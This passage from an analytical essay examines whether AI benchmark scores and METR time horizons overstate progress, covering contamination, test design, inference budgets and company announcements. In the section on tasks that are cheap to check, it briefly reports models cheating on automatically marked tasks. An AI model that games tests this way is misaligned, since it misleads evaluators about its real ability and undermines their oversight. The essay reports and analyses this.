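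Nothing about how AI works requires this particular curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles, compares it with a curve in which the model's chance of success decays exponentially with the time a person needs for the task. This alternative assumes that the model is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work. The two curves ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. That is reassuring for a trend that covers several orders of magnitude, but much less so for a comparison of models released a month apart.

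Barry tried about ten other curves on METR's data. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Using only METR's private tasks cut the 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this excluded a few research tasks on which the model had done very well.

Errors in the human times also push the newest estimates up. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, just as the top scorers in an exam are more likely to have had a lucky day. Barry estimated the effect by adding noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 by 36%,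 to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly affected the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Barry considers the result very uncertain and couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

These adjustments overlap, so they can't be added together, and most leave the estimate inside METR's original interval. But nearly all of them lower the newest models' horizons more than the older ones', which makes them a bigger problem for claims of recent acceleration than random error would be. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours, the average doubling time since GPT-4 would lengthen only from about 4.6 months to 5.1. The average doubling time since GPT-5, whose horizon Lee puts at about 3 hours, would lengthen from 3 months to about 4.5.

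Kwa likewise says that errors in the human completion times have little effect on the long-run trend, because METR's task lengths cover a factor of roughly 10,000, or about thirteen doublings. But Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a consistent error in the estimates for long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

### One capability or several

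A scale with even units would still be misleading if it combined abilities that grow at different speeds. Zhu's August 2026 study found one dominant factor behind the scores on twelve benchmarks. A factor is a hidden quantity that would explain why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Zhu also tested whether one factor was enough, and standard rules for deciding how many to keep supported only one.

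Some of this agreement could reflect the passage of time, since newer models do better on nearly everything. After Zhu removed the trend with release date, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true fall could have been anywhere from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Zhu had also expected the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools to form a factor of their own, but they didn't under the rule chosen in advance.

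Zhu got a different answer with another test, which hid the scores on one work-related benchmark at a time and tried to predict them from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. A single index is therefore a good guide to which model is better overall, though it probably misses a little real structure in the scores.

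Neither result shows that different abilities grow at the same rate. Zhu's data show that the benchmarks rise together, but they could do so at very different rates. If coding ability rose steadily by 10 units a year and visual ability by 4, the two would correlate perfectly across a series of models, and factor analysis would find a single factor.

METR's work in other fields provides more direct evidence. Kwa reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. At one doubling every seven months, that gap is three to four years of progress. METR still found similar exponential trends across the fields it studied, which suggests that the fields differ more in how long their horizons are than in how fast they grow. However, METR also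 found that how long a task takes people predicted models' success poorly on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

If abilities do grow at different speeds, a change in the mix of tests can look like acceleration. An index that gives equal weight to the coding and visual abilities in the example would rise by 7 units a year. If designers then added coding tests until coding made up 80% of the index, it would rise by 8.8 units a year, about a quarter faster, even though neither ability was improving any faster. Something like this may have happened around 2024, when reasoning models arrived and new benchmarks increasingly tested reasoning. But in this example, even an index of coding tests alone would rise by only 10 units a year, 43% faster than the equally weighted one. A change in the mix could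 double the measured rate only if the old index consisted mainly of abilities growing less than half as fast as the ones that replaced them.

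## Whether rising scores reflect better models or better preparation for the test

Even an unchanged set of tests can overstate progress if each generation of models is better prepared for it than the last. A model may have seen the answers during training, or its developer may have trained it on very similar tasks. It may have found a way to pass without doing the intended task, or the evaluators may have let it use more computing power on each answer. Any of these can raise a score, but it raises the measured growth rate only if newer models benefit more than older ones did.

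### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it soon became a standard test of AI coding. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives safety as one reason for creating it, because the ability to do software engineering without help was a key part of one risk level in the company's safety policy. Like the original SWE-bench, the test uses real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the unrepaired code, but can't see the tests that its repair has to pass. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three checking each one, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly marked.

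Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed after some early leaps, and the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers had reviewed each one.

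The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One task's tests, for example, rejected any repair without a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't specify, and the remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

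These percentages apply only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI audited. Of those 138 tasks, 59.4% is 82, or 16.4% of the full test. If models could pass those 82 only with inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. Faulty marking would therefore have made the latest progress look slower than it was.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. The bug reports and repairs come from public code, which many AI developers use to train their models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human repair or the exact wording of details in the bug report.

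OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the bug report didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the setting from a later release of the software. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test, and the record score had risen by about that much in six months. This doesn't show that contamination produced the whole rise, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had also solved.

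OpenAI concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflected exposure to it during training. Its audit is good evidence that models had seen some answers, but weaker evidence that this exposure was growing. OpenAI audited only recent models, and older ones could also have seen the repairs, which were all public before SWE-bench existed. Exposure probably grew as people discussed the tasks online, but the published figures are not enough to calculate how much this affected the growth rate of scores.

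OpenAI now recommends SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. No model could reproduce a complete human-written fix from that test. Changing tests makes current scores more believable, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

### How leaked answers affect growth

A leak that helps every generation equally makes growth look slower, because weaker models have more to gain from it. Suppose an older model can really solve 40% of a test and a newer one 80%, and each always gets a question right if its answer has leaked:

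| Answers leaked to the older model | Answers leaked to the newer model | Scores | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% and 80% | 40 points |
| 10% | 10% | 46% and 82% | 36 points |
| None | 10% | 40% and 82% | 42 points |
| None | 50% | 40% and 90% | 50 points |

Half the answers would have to leak between the two generations to raise a 40-point gain to 50 points. The distortion is larger on the log-odds scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, where growth is 45% higher in the last row than in the first.

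Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that easy questions leak more than hard ones, which specialists write and fewer people share. New models would usually solve the easy questions anyway, so this pattern would also hold down measured growth. SWE-bench Verified is an exception because inside knowledge helped most on its tasks with unfair tests. In Esposito and Zhang's mathematical model, a question's power to distinguish between models falls in proportion to its exposure, so an exposure of 0.5 halves it. They treat this loss of precision separately from the upward bias that could inflate measured growth.

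Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested how a capability scale changes when the suspect benchmarks are removed. The scale combines 4,605 scores and uses ten benchmarks to link older models with newer ones. Zhu looked for benchmarks that were unexpectedly easy or hard for models from particular years, after allowing for the models' overall ability. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test showed this pattern. Contamination can cause it, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

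Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models and did not slow measured progress. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average ability of models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten linking benchmarks and by 1.55 without the six. If contamination on the six had produced much of the growth, the second figure should have been clearly lower. But the comparison can't rule out contamination in the remaining benchmarks, and an error that stretches the whole scale evenly would not show up in standard deviations.

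The distances between individual models were less stable. Zhu also used these distances to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI ability was falling. In one version of the estimate, removing the six benchmarks cut the fall from about 59% a year to 32%. The change was smaller under Zhu's main method and could have been zero.

### Public and private tests

If leaked answers were the main reason that tests stop being useful, tests with hidden answers should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this difference in 60 language benchmarks. They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected in that gap:

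saturation index = exp(−(gap / error)²)

An index near 1 means that the test can no longer separate the top five models. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was too weak to be statistically clear. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between public and private benchmarks.

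That result is only weak evidence against leaked answers as the main cause, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated. Even if private benchmarks were only half as likely to saturate as public ones, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four were saturated, and the private rate would then look no lower than the public one.

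The index also measures how closely the top models' scores cluster, not how quickly the models reached those scores. On a test with 400 questions, five models scoring between 93% and 95% would give an index of about 0.93. Five models scoring between 38% and 40% would give 0.98, even though they might not have improved for years. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Their study is therefore evidence about why tests stop separating the top models, but only indirect evidence about whether earlier score gains reflected real improvement.

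Hiding a test's answers wouldn't stop developers from preparing their models on similar questions. Nor would it keep the test useful if models were really getting better, since real improvement also leads to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeatedly optimising models for a fixed style of test brings the top scores closer together, but they can't tell from their data whether this or real improvement is the cause.

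### Training for a type of task

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, is the best-known version of this complaint about METR's chart. In 2025 the best models' time horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. METR's documentation also described the topics, which in this range were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. A developer could easily buy or generate practice tasks on the same topics, and even one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

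A developer could inflate its models' time horizons by accident, and the post doesn't claim that any company did so to impress METR. Companies have other reasons to want models that are good at machine learning and security, and OpenAI had openly trained for such skills.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows how much one topic can affect a score. The model succeeded on about 60% of METR's one-to-two-hour tasks, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours long. Only six tasks fell in that range, most of them cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on such contests for safety reasons. If so, training the next model on them would have lengthened its horizon without changing its other abilities much.

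The post also claimed that METR's logistic curve made a steady exponential almost inevitable. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied with a refit that used a different curve and still found exponential growth. The employee attributed this to METR's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. The critic accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter and said the overlap between METR's topics and companies' priorities was the greater risk.

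This reply answers the statistical objection but not the objection about preparation. Another commenter gave METR's raw scores as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's, but the five-point gap between their scores is only eight or nine tasks on a suite of 170, before allowing for METR's weighting. Practice that helped with only that many tasks could therefore double the measured horizon.

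Kwa agreed in the same discussion that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the measure's main limitations. Kwa still defended the long-run growth rate in METR's January 2026 note (METR, 2026). That month, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which reduced the influence of any single task but didn't change the suite's focus on technical work.

Targeted training is more likely than leaked answers to have distorted the recent growth in scores, because companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024. Scores on WeirdML V2 have not accelerated, which fits this explanation. But targeted training also gives models real skills, so only the score gains that don't carry over to other work should count as inflation. Nobody has measured how large those gains are, or whether they have grown.

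### Tasks that are cheap to check

Better test design may not solve the problem because, as Kwa's note explains, any task that a program can mark can also be used to train a model. To build markable tasks that don't overstate performance on real work, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' training exercises, with far less money.

Tasks that can't be marked automatically take a lot of work to score, and even those that can are a lot of work if people have to be timed on them. According to a comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the incomplete human timings for two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years. Designers therefore have good reason to prefer short, self-contained tasks with clear criteria for passing. Such tasks leave out much of what makes work hard. For instance, maintainers rejected about half the AI-written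 fixes that had passed their projects' tests.

Choosing tasks that are easy to check mainly affects the level of scores, as long as the selection stays the same. It can also affect how fast scores rise if companies train more heavily on such tasks, because the tested part of a job then improves faster than the rest. Kwa describes another possible bias, which arises because METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. If the designers guess well, measured progress will be fast over those years partly because they picked tasks that models were about to master.

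Models can also cheat on automatically marked tasks, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In its January 2026 revision, METR had already changed or removed tasks that were easy to exploit or had marking errors. Better models are likely to find more loopholes, including ones that reviewers miss, so cheating could easily inflate scores more as models improve, unless reviewers improve faster.

### Spending more on each answer

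A larger inference budget can also raise a score without any change to the model. Evaluators usually measure the budget in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. They can plot the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used, which gives a curve that normally rises and then flattens. An invented example shows why the curve matters:

| Token budget per task | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
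|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| 1 million | 28% | 40% | 12 points |
| 10 million | 30% | 55% | 25 points |

Suppose an analyst compares the older model at 100,000 tokens with the newer one at 10 million, and the score rises by 35 points. The larger budget adds 10 points to the older model's score, which is 29% of the rise, but it adds 31 points to the newer model's score, or 89%. Both are correct estimates of the budget's share, and they differ because the newer model's main improvement is its better use of extra tokens.

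McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured real curves of this kind. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and all used the same scaffold:

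| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
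| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Larger token budgets may still matter on the two software tests, despite the small gains, because the usual budgets were already large and the experiment less than doubled them. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they ran out of tokens. HealthBench is more convincing evidence of a limit, because a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it is based on only 12 problems.

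Newer models usually scored higher than older ones when given large budgets. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while those of later models generally kept rising. A test with a small fixed budget would therefore understate progress, and by more with each generation. Raising the budget with every release can overstate it.

Some of the gains depended on scoring rules that let models submit up to 999 answers to a task and gave credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Most users can't tell a model at once whether its answer is right, so the larger gain is weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use.

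The scaffold can also change scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page marks the benchmark as flawed and notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable. The scaffold seems to matter less on METR's tasks. According to another comment under the *bigger boat* post, METR found no significant difference when it replaced its own scaffold with OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Better scaffolds could therefore raise scores without any improvement in the models, but they probably don't explain much of the growth on METR's chart.

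### How much growth comes from spending

Rising budgets can't explain all the progress, because newer models did better even when McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same budget. The newer models also used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve on four of the six benchmarks in a further analysis. But the experiment covers less than a year of releases and doesn't show what share of a multi-year trend came from rising budgets.

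*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with more expensive models. It also found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Both can be true because a new best score can cost more to reach than the previous best did, even though the price of matching the older score falls quickly.

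The philosopher Toby Ord worries that inference costs will limit progress, because users pay them every time they run a model. Epoch AI replied that this burden may not last, because the cost of any given ability falls so quickly. It also argued that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they couldn't do before at any cost, including many of METR's. However, it agreed with Ord that this training works largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. The effects of better training and higher spending are therefore hard to separate, as in the invented example.

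METR's data suggest that spending has grown mainly because the tasks have got longer. A ten-hour task can cost a model ten times as much as a one-hour task and still cost the same fraction of a person's pay. Rough estimates from token counts and list prices put successful runs near each model's time horizon at about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend. Counting every run that cost more than 1/32 of the human cost as a failure still gives a time horizon that has doubled about every three months since 2024. The cost estimates cover only successful runs, which are probably cheaper than average, but a rising share of human cost is unlikely to explain most of the trend.

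### Why a buyer and a forecaster can disagree

Extra spending can be well worth the money even when it reveals nothing new about a model. Suppose the newer model in the invented example costs $3 per million tokens, and a person would charge $600 per task. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million adds $27 per task, or $2,700 for 100 tasks. The model then completes 55 tasks instead of 40, and paying people to do those extra 15 would have cost $9,000. The larger budget is therefore worth buying for anyone who can easily spot the failures.

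The improvement is real for that buyer. But a forecaster would be wrong to chart the two scores as successive models, because the same model produced both and the 15-point difference came entirely from the budget.

The mistake matters most when the forecaster extends the trend line. A company can raise its spending from 3% of human cost to 100% only once, which is a 33-fold increase, or about five doublings. AI would cost as much as people after about five years if the share doubled every year, or about two and a half years if it quadrupled every year. Beyond that point, a buyer would need some other reason to prefer the AI, such as speed, and further growth would have to come from better models or cheaper computing.

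## What company announcements show about the pace

When a model can score 40% or 55% depending on its budget, the company that built it usually chooses which figure to publish at launch. The company also chooses which benchmarks to show, how many attempts the model gets at each question, which rivals to include, and whether to run the tests itself. Even when all these choices are reasonable, the score can be impossible to compare with last year's. Costa's audit doesn't establish how much of the public record comes from developers, but their announcements are often the earliest evidence about a new model.

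The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports the average score from eight runs on problems from the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, but gives "pass@8" for a physics benchmark. Pass@8 normally means that a model gets credit for a problem if any of eight attempts is right. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, it would average 30% but score about 94% on pass@8.

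Google used pass@8 for every model in the physics comparison, so the metric didn't put rivals at a disadvantage. Comparisons over time are riskier, because a chart with last year's average next to this year's pass@8 score would show performance tripling even if the model hadn't changed.

### Publishing the best of several scores

A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score benefits from luck. Suppose every version has a true score of 60% on some test, but chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, a single version will score 60%, the best of ten about 63.1%, and the best of 27 about 64%.

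Whether this also raises the growth rate depends on what the company did last time. If the next generation of the model really deserves 66%, the true gain is 6 points:

| Versions tested, older model | Versions tested, newer model | Published scores | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% and 66% | 6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 63.1% and 69.1% | 6 points |
| 1 | 10 | 60% and 69.1% | 9.1 points |
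| 10 | 27 | 63.1% and 70% | 6.9 points |

A company that starts reporting only its best-scoring version can inflate its apparent growth by half, as in the third row. Choosing from more versions after that adds much less, because each extra version is less likely to beat the best one so far. Even the best of 100 would gain only about 5 points from luck. This luck can therefore distort a comparison between two launches, but it can't keep inflating a trend for years unless the scores also become noisier.

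### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score for its unreleased model o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard maths problems. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that every available model solved less than 2% of the problems, while o3 solved over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The model went on sale the following April. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that Epoch AI tested it and found a score of about 10%.

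Both the model and the settings had changed in the meantime. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the 25% was probably an upper limit, reached with a version that used more computing than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI described the released version as "tuned for speed". Nobody outside the company can say how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the settings without a score for the December model with little computing or the April model with a lot.

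Chen had mentioned the settings, so the announcement wasn't false. But a chart of progress usually shows one number per model, and the choice of number here greatly affects the apparent gain. From a previous best of 2%, the announced score is a gain of 23 points and the released model's score is a gain of 8. On the log-odds scale that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, the smaller gain is about 60% of the larger one.

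The announced figure would also make later progress look too slow. If the next public model had scored 25% in Epoch AI's test, it would have improved on the public version of o3 by 15 points, but a chart that used OpenAI's December figure for o3 would have shown no progress. A single inflated score therefore makes growth look faster before it and slower after it, and an analyst can mistake either effect for a real change in pace.

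OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark raised a separate doubt. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the test. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside to test models on answers no developer had seen. Epoch AI was free to publish any model's results, but it needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it got only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

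OpenAI's agreement not to train on the material was only verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Outsiders can't easily verify such a promise. The drop from 25% to 10% is not a sign that OpenAI broke it, because training on the solutions would probably have helped the released model too.

Google's 2025 gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad also came from a different model than the one available to the public. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI's report on its tests of the public model, warns readers about this difference. Google called the public model a "variation" of the one that reached the gold-medal standard.

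### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard with no fixed questions. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model.

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on a leaderboard based on users' votes, which confused users who didn't find it that good. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". The leaderboard's operators, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. They published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results, added the version that people could download, and changed their rules. The ranking showed how well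 Meta could tune a model to please voters, but it was poor evidence about the model that Meta had released.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond Meta. They examined about two million votes and 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 private versions in one month before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rival models.

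The operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thought this missed the point, because a company can still use its private scores to choose which model to release, and the public never sees the other scores. In *Our Response*, the operators also argued that any bias from selection "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. They promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

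How much a company could gain by choosing the best-scoring version of a model depends on why the versions' scores differ. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points to a rating. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. After 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance moves a rating by about 8 points, so the best of ten identical versions would gain only about 12. A gain of 100 points would require versions that differ in how much voters like them.

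The operators are therefore right that fresh votes will remove the part of the advantage due to luck, but those votes won't remove the part that comes from picking the version best suited to the leaderboard's voters. In a statement reported by The Decoder, the operators said it was positive if testing helped models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". That is a weak defence of the leaderboard as a measure of general ability, though a fair one if it is only meant to measure what voters prefer.

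Access to the leaderboard's data may matter more than the number of private versions. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. If companies collect more of this data every year and train on it, their models' ratings could rise faster than the models' other abilities. METR chooses its own tasks and runs the models itself, so neither practice directly inflates its time horizons.

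### Gemini 4 Argon

By 2026, the benchmark tables in launch announcements had become long and detailed. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's new flagship model on 30 September, and Google opened it to the public on 13 October. Google's table for the public launch compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 19 tests.

Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026) counts 14 tests on which Argon came top. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by an AI system, counts 13 outright wins and one tie. It also found that Google itself had tested Argon in ten of the 19 rows.

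Counting wins gives a flattering picture of the coding results. Argon won two of the four coding tests narrowly and lost the other two by about ten points each, which left it with the lowest average of the three models that Actu Alt Plus compares:

| Coding test | Argon | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Vibe Code Bench | 91.9% | 90.3% |
| FrontierSWE | 55.0% | 65.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
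| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.4% | 66.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Average of the four | 70.6% | 73.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Google also advertised Argon's first place on the Vals Index, an outside ranking based on work in areas such as finance, law and coding. Argon scored 68.9% and the runner-up 67.0%. The Stochastic Parrot identifies the runner-up as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Google left out of its table. Actu Alt Plus attributes the 67.0% score to Opus 5.5 instead.

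An independent tester tried Argon before the public could. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a score of 57% on Terminal-Bench, almost exactly Google's figure. It reports 60% for Opus 5.5, compared with 66.4% in Google's table, so Google evidently hadn't understated its rival's performance. The 6-point difference between the two measurements of Opus 5.5 is also larger than Argon's lead on DeepSWE, Vibe Code Bench or the Vals Index. Different test conditions could easily have reversed any of those wins.

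Google's Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's own intelligence index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, but it used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. At the launch discount, a task cost 40% less with Argon than with Astra, but at the standard price it would cost about 20% more. An outside test can therefore confirm a company's score without showing which model is more efficient.

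The most useful way to judge the growth rate is to compare a new model with what other companies had already released. Argon scored 23 points higher than Google's previous model of this class, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had scored 30 on the same index a little over seven months earlier. But Argon only matched Astra, so its launch did not raise the highest score on the index. On Terminal-Bench, Argon scored 53 points higher than its predecessor and still finished behind three existing models. A company can therefore accurately announce its biggest advance in months when it is mostly catching up with others.

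Not every ability improved, either. On a test of factual knowledge, Argon was much more likely than its leading rivals to decline questions it couldn't answer, but its accuracy was 5 points below its predecessor's. *Gemini 4 Argon relance le débat sur la fiabilité des benchmarks* (Nacer, 2026) also describes doubts about how the model behaves in real situations, based on feedback from inside Google reported by Bloomberg and on an evaluation by Andon Labs.

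### Results that anyone can check

Outsiders can verify some announcements without trusting the company's tests. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar (2026) explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Outsiders can therefore confirm the result without knowing the model's settings, its training data or how many attempts it made.

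Those details matter again when somebody uses the result to measure growth, because one solved problem doesn't show how often the model succeeds. If OpenAI's model solved one of the five famous problems it tried, it is far more capable than if it solved one of 5,000. The amount of human help matters too. A model that chose its own approach has done more than one that filled in the details of a mathematician's plan, even though both proofs would pass the computer's check.

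Company announcements can make progress look faster than it is when they leave out how many problems were attempted. Suppose a company tries 20 open math problems one year and solves two, then tries 200 of similar difficulty the next year and solves ten. It can announce five times as many solutions, even though its success rate has fallen from 10% to 5%. It is unclear whether its models have improved, because the company may have solved more problems by spending ten times as much on computing.

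A company could also make growth look too slow by trying only a few problems, or by publishing only its solutions to the most famous ones. Even if we don't know how many problems the company tried, a proof like this one is strong evidence of the level AI has reached. It sets a minimum for that level that can't be explained away by contaminated tests or lenient marking, since there was no published solution for the model to have seen. But it doesn't show when AI first became able to do such work, because an earlier model might have succeeded with the same budget and help.

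OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath. Outsiders couldn't run the model that got this score, but the percentage included its failures, and Epoch AI could later test another model on the same benchmark.

### Timing and motive

Companies also choose when to announce a model. OpenAI described o3's results about four months before releasing the model, a gap nearly as long as METR's 131-day doubling time. An analyst who dates some models by announcement and others by release can therefore misplace a point on the chart by almost one doubling time.

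Release dates are also an imperfect guide to the pace of progress, because companies have models for some time before releasing them, and that delay can change. Suppose it grows from two months to eight over a two-year period, perhaps because safety testing takes longer. The public models would then show only 18 months of progress in those 24 months, so progress would look a quarter slower than it was inside the company. If the delay shrank, progress would look faster than it was.

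Google's 2026 releases show how timing can create an apparent jump. In early September, Shao (2026) noted in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the company still had not released its new flagship. On a chart of flagship models alone, Google's score on Artificial Analysis's index stays at 30 for seven months and then rises to 53. Adding the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had already scored 41, splits that rise into two steps of about the same size.

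Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to emphasise speed. Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the launch as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Investors reward signs of rapid progress, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Regulators may respond to the same signs with tighter rules, so companies also have a reason to sound more cautious in safety documents.

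Google's publications about Argon give very different impressions of the pace of AI progress. According to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), the company told customers that engineers using the model had submitted over 35% more agent-written code and that the Chrome team had done months of restructuring in weeks. In its safety report the same month, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Both can be true, because writing code is only one part of research, and the contrast doesn't show that Google slanted either account.

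A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but not to assume it is false. Claims are more believable when the company gains little by making them. Google had a strong incentive to present Argon as the best coding model, so its own table is fairly good evidence that Argon wasn't. OpenAI's report that its own SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress is also more believable because OpenAI gained little by saying so.

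## What people and models report about AI speedups

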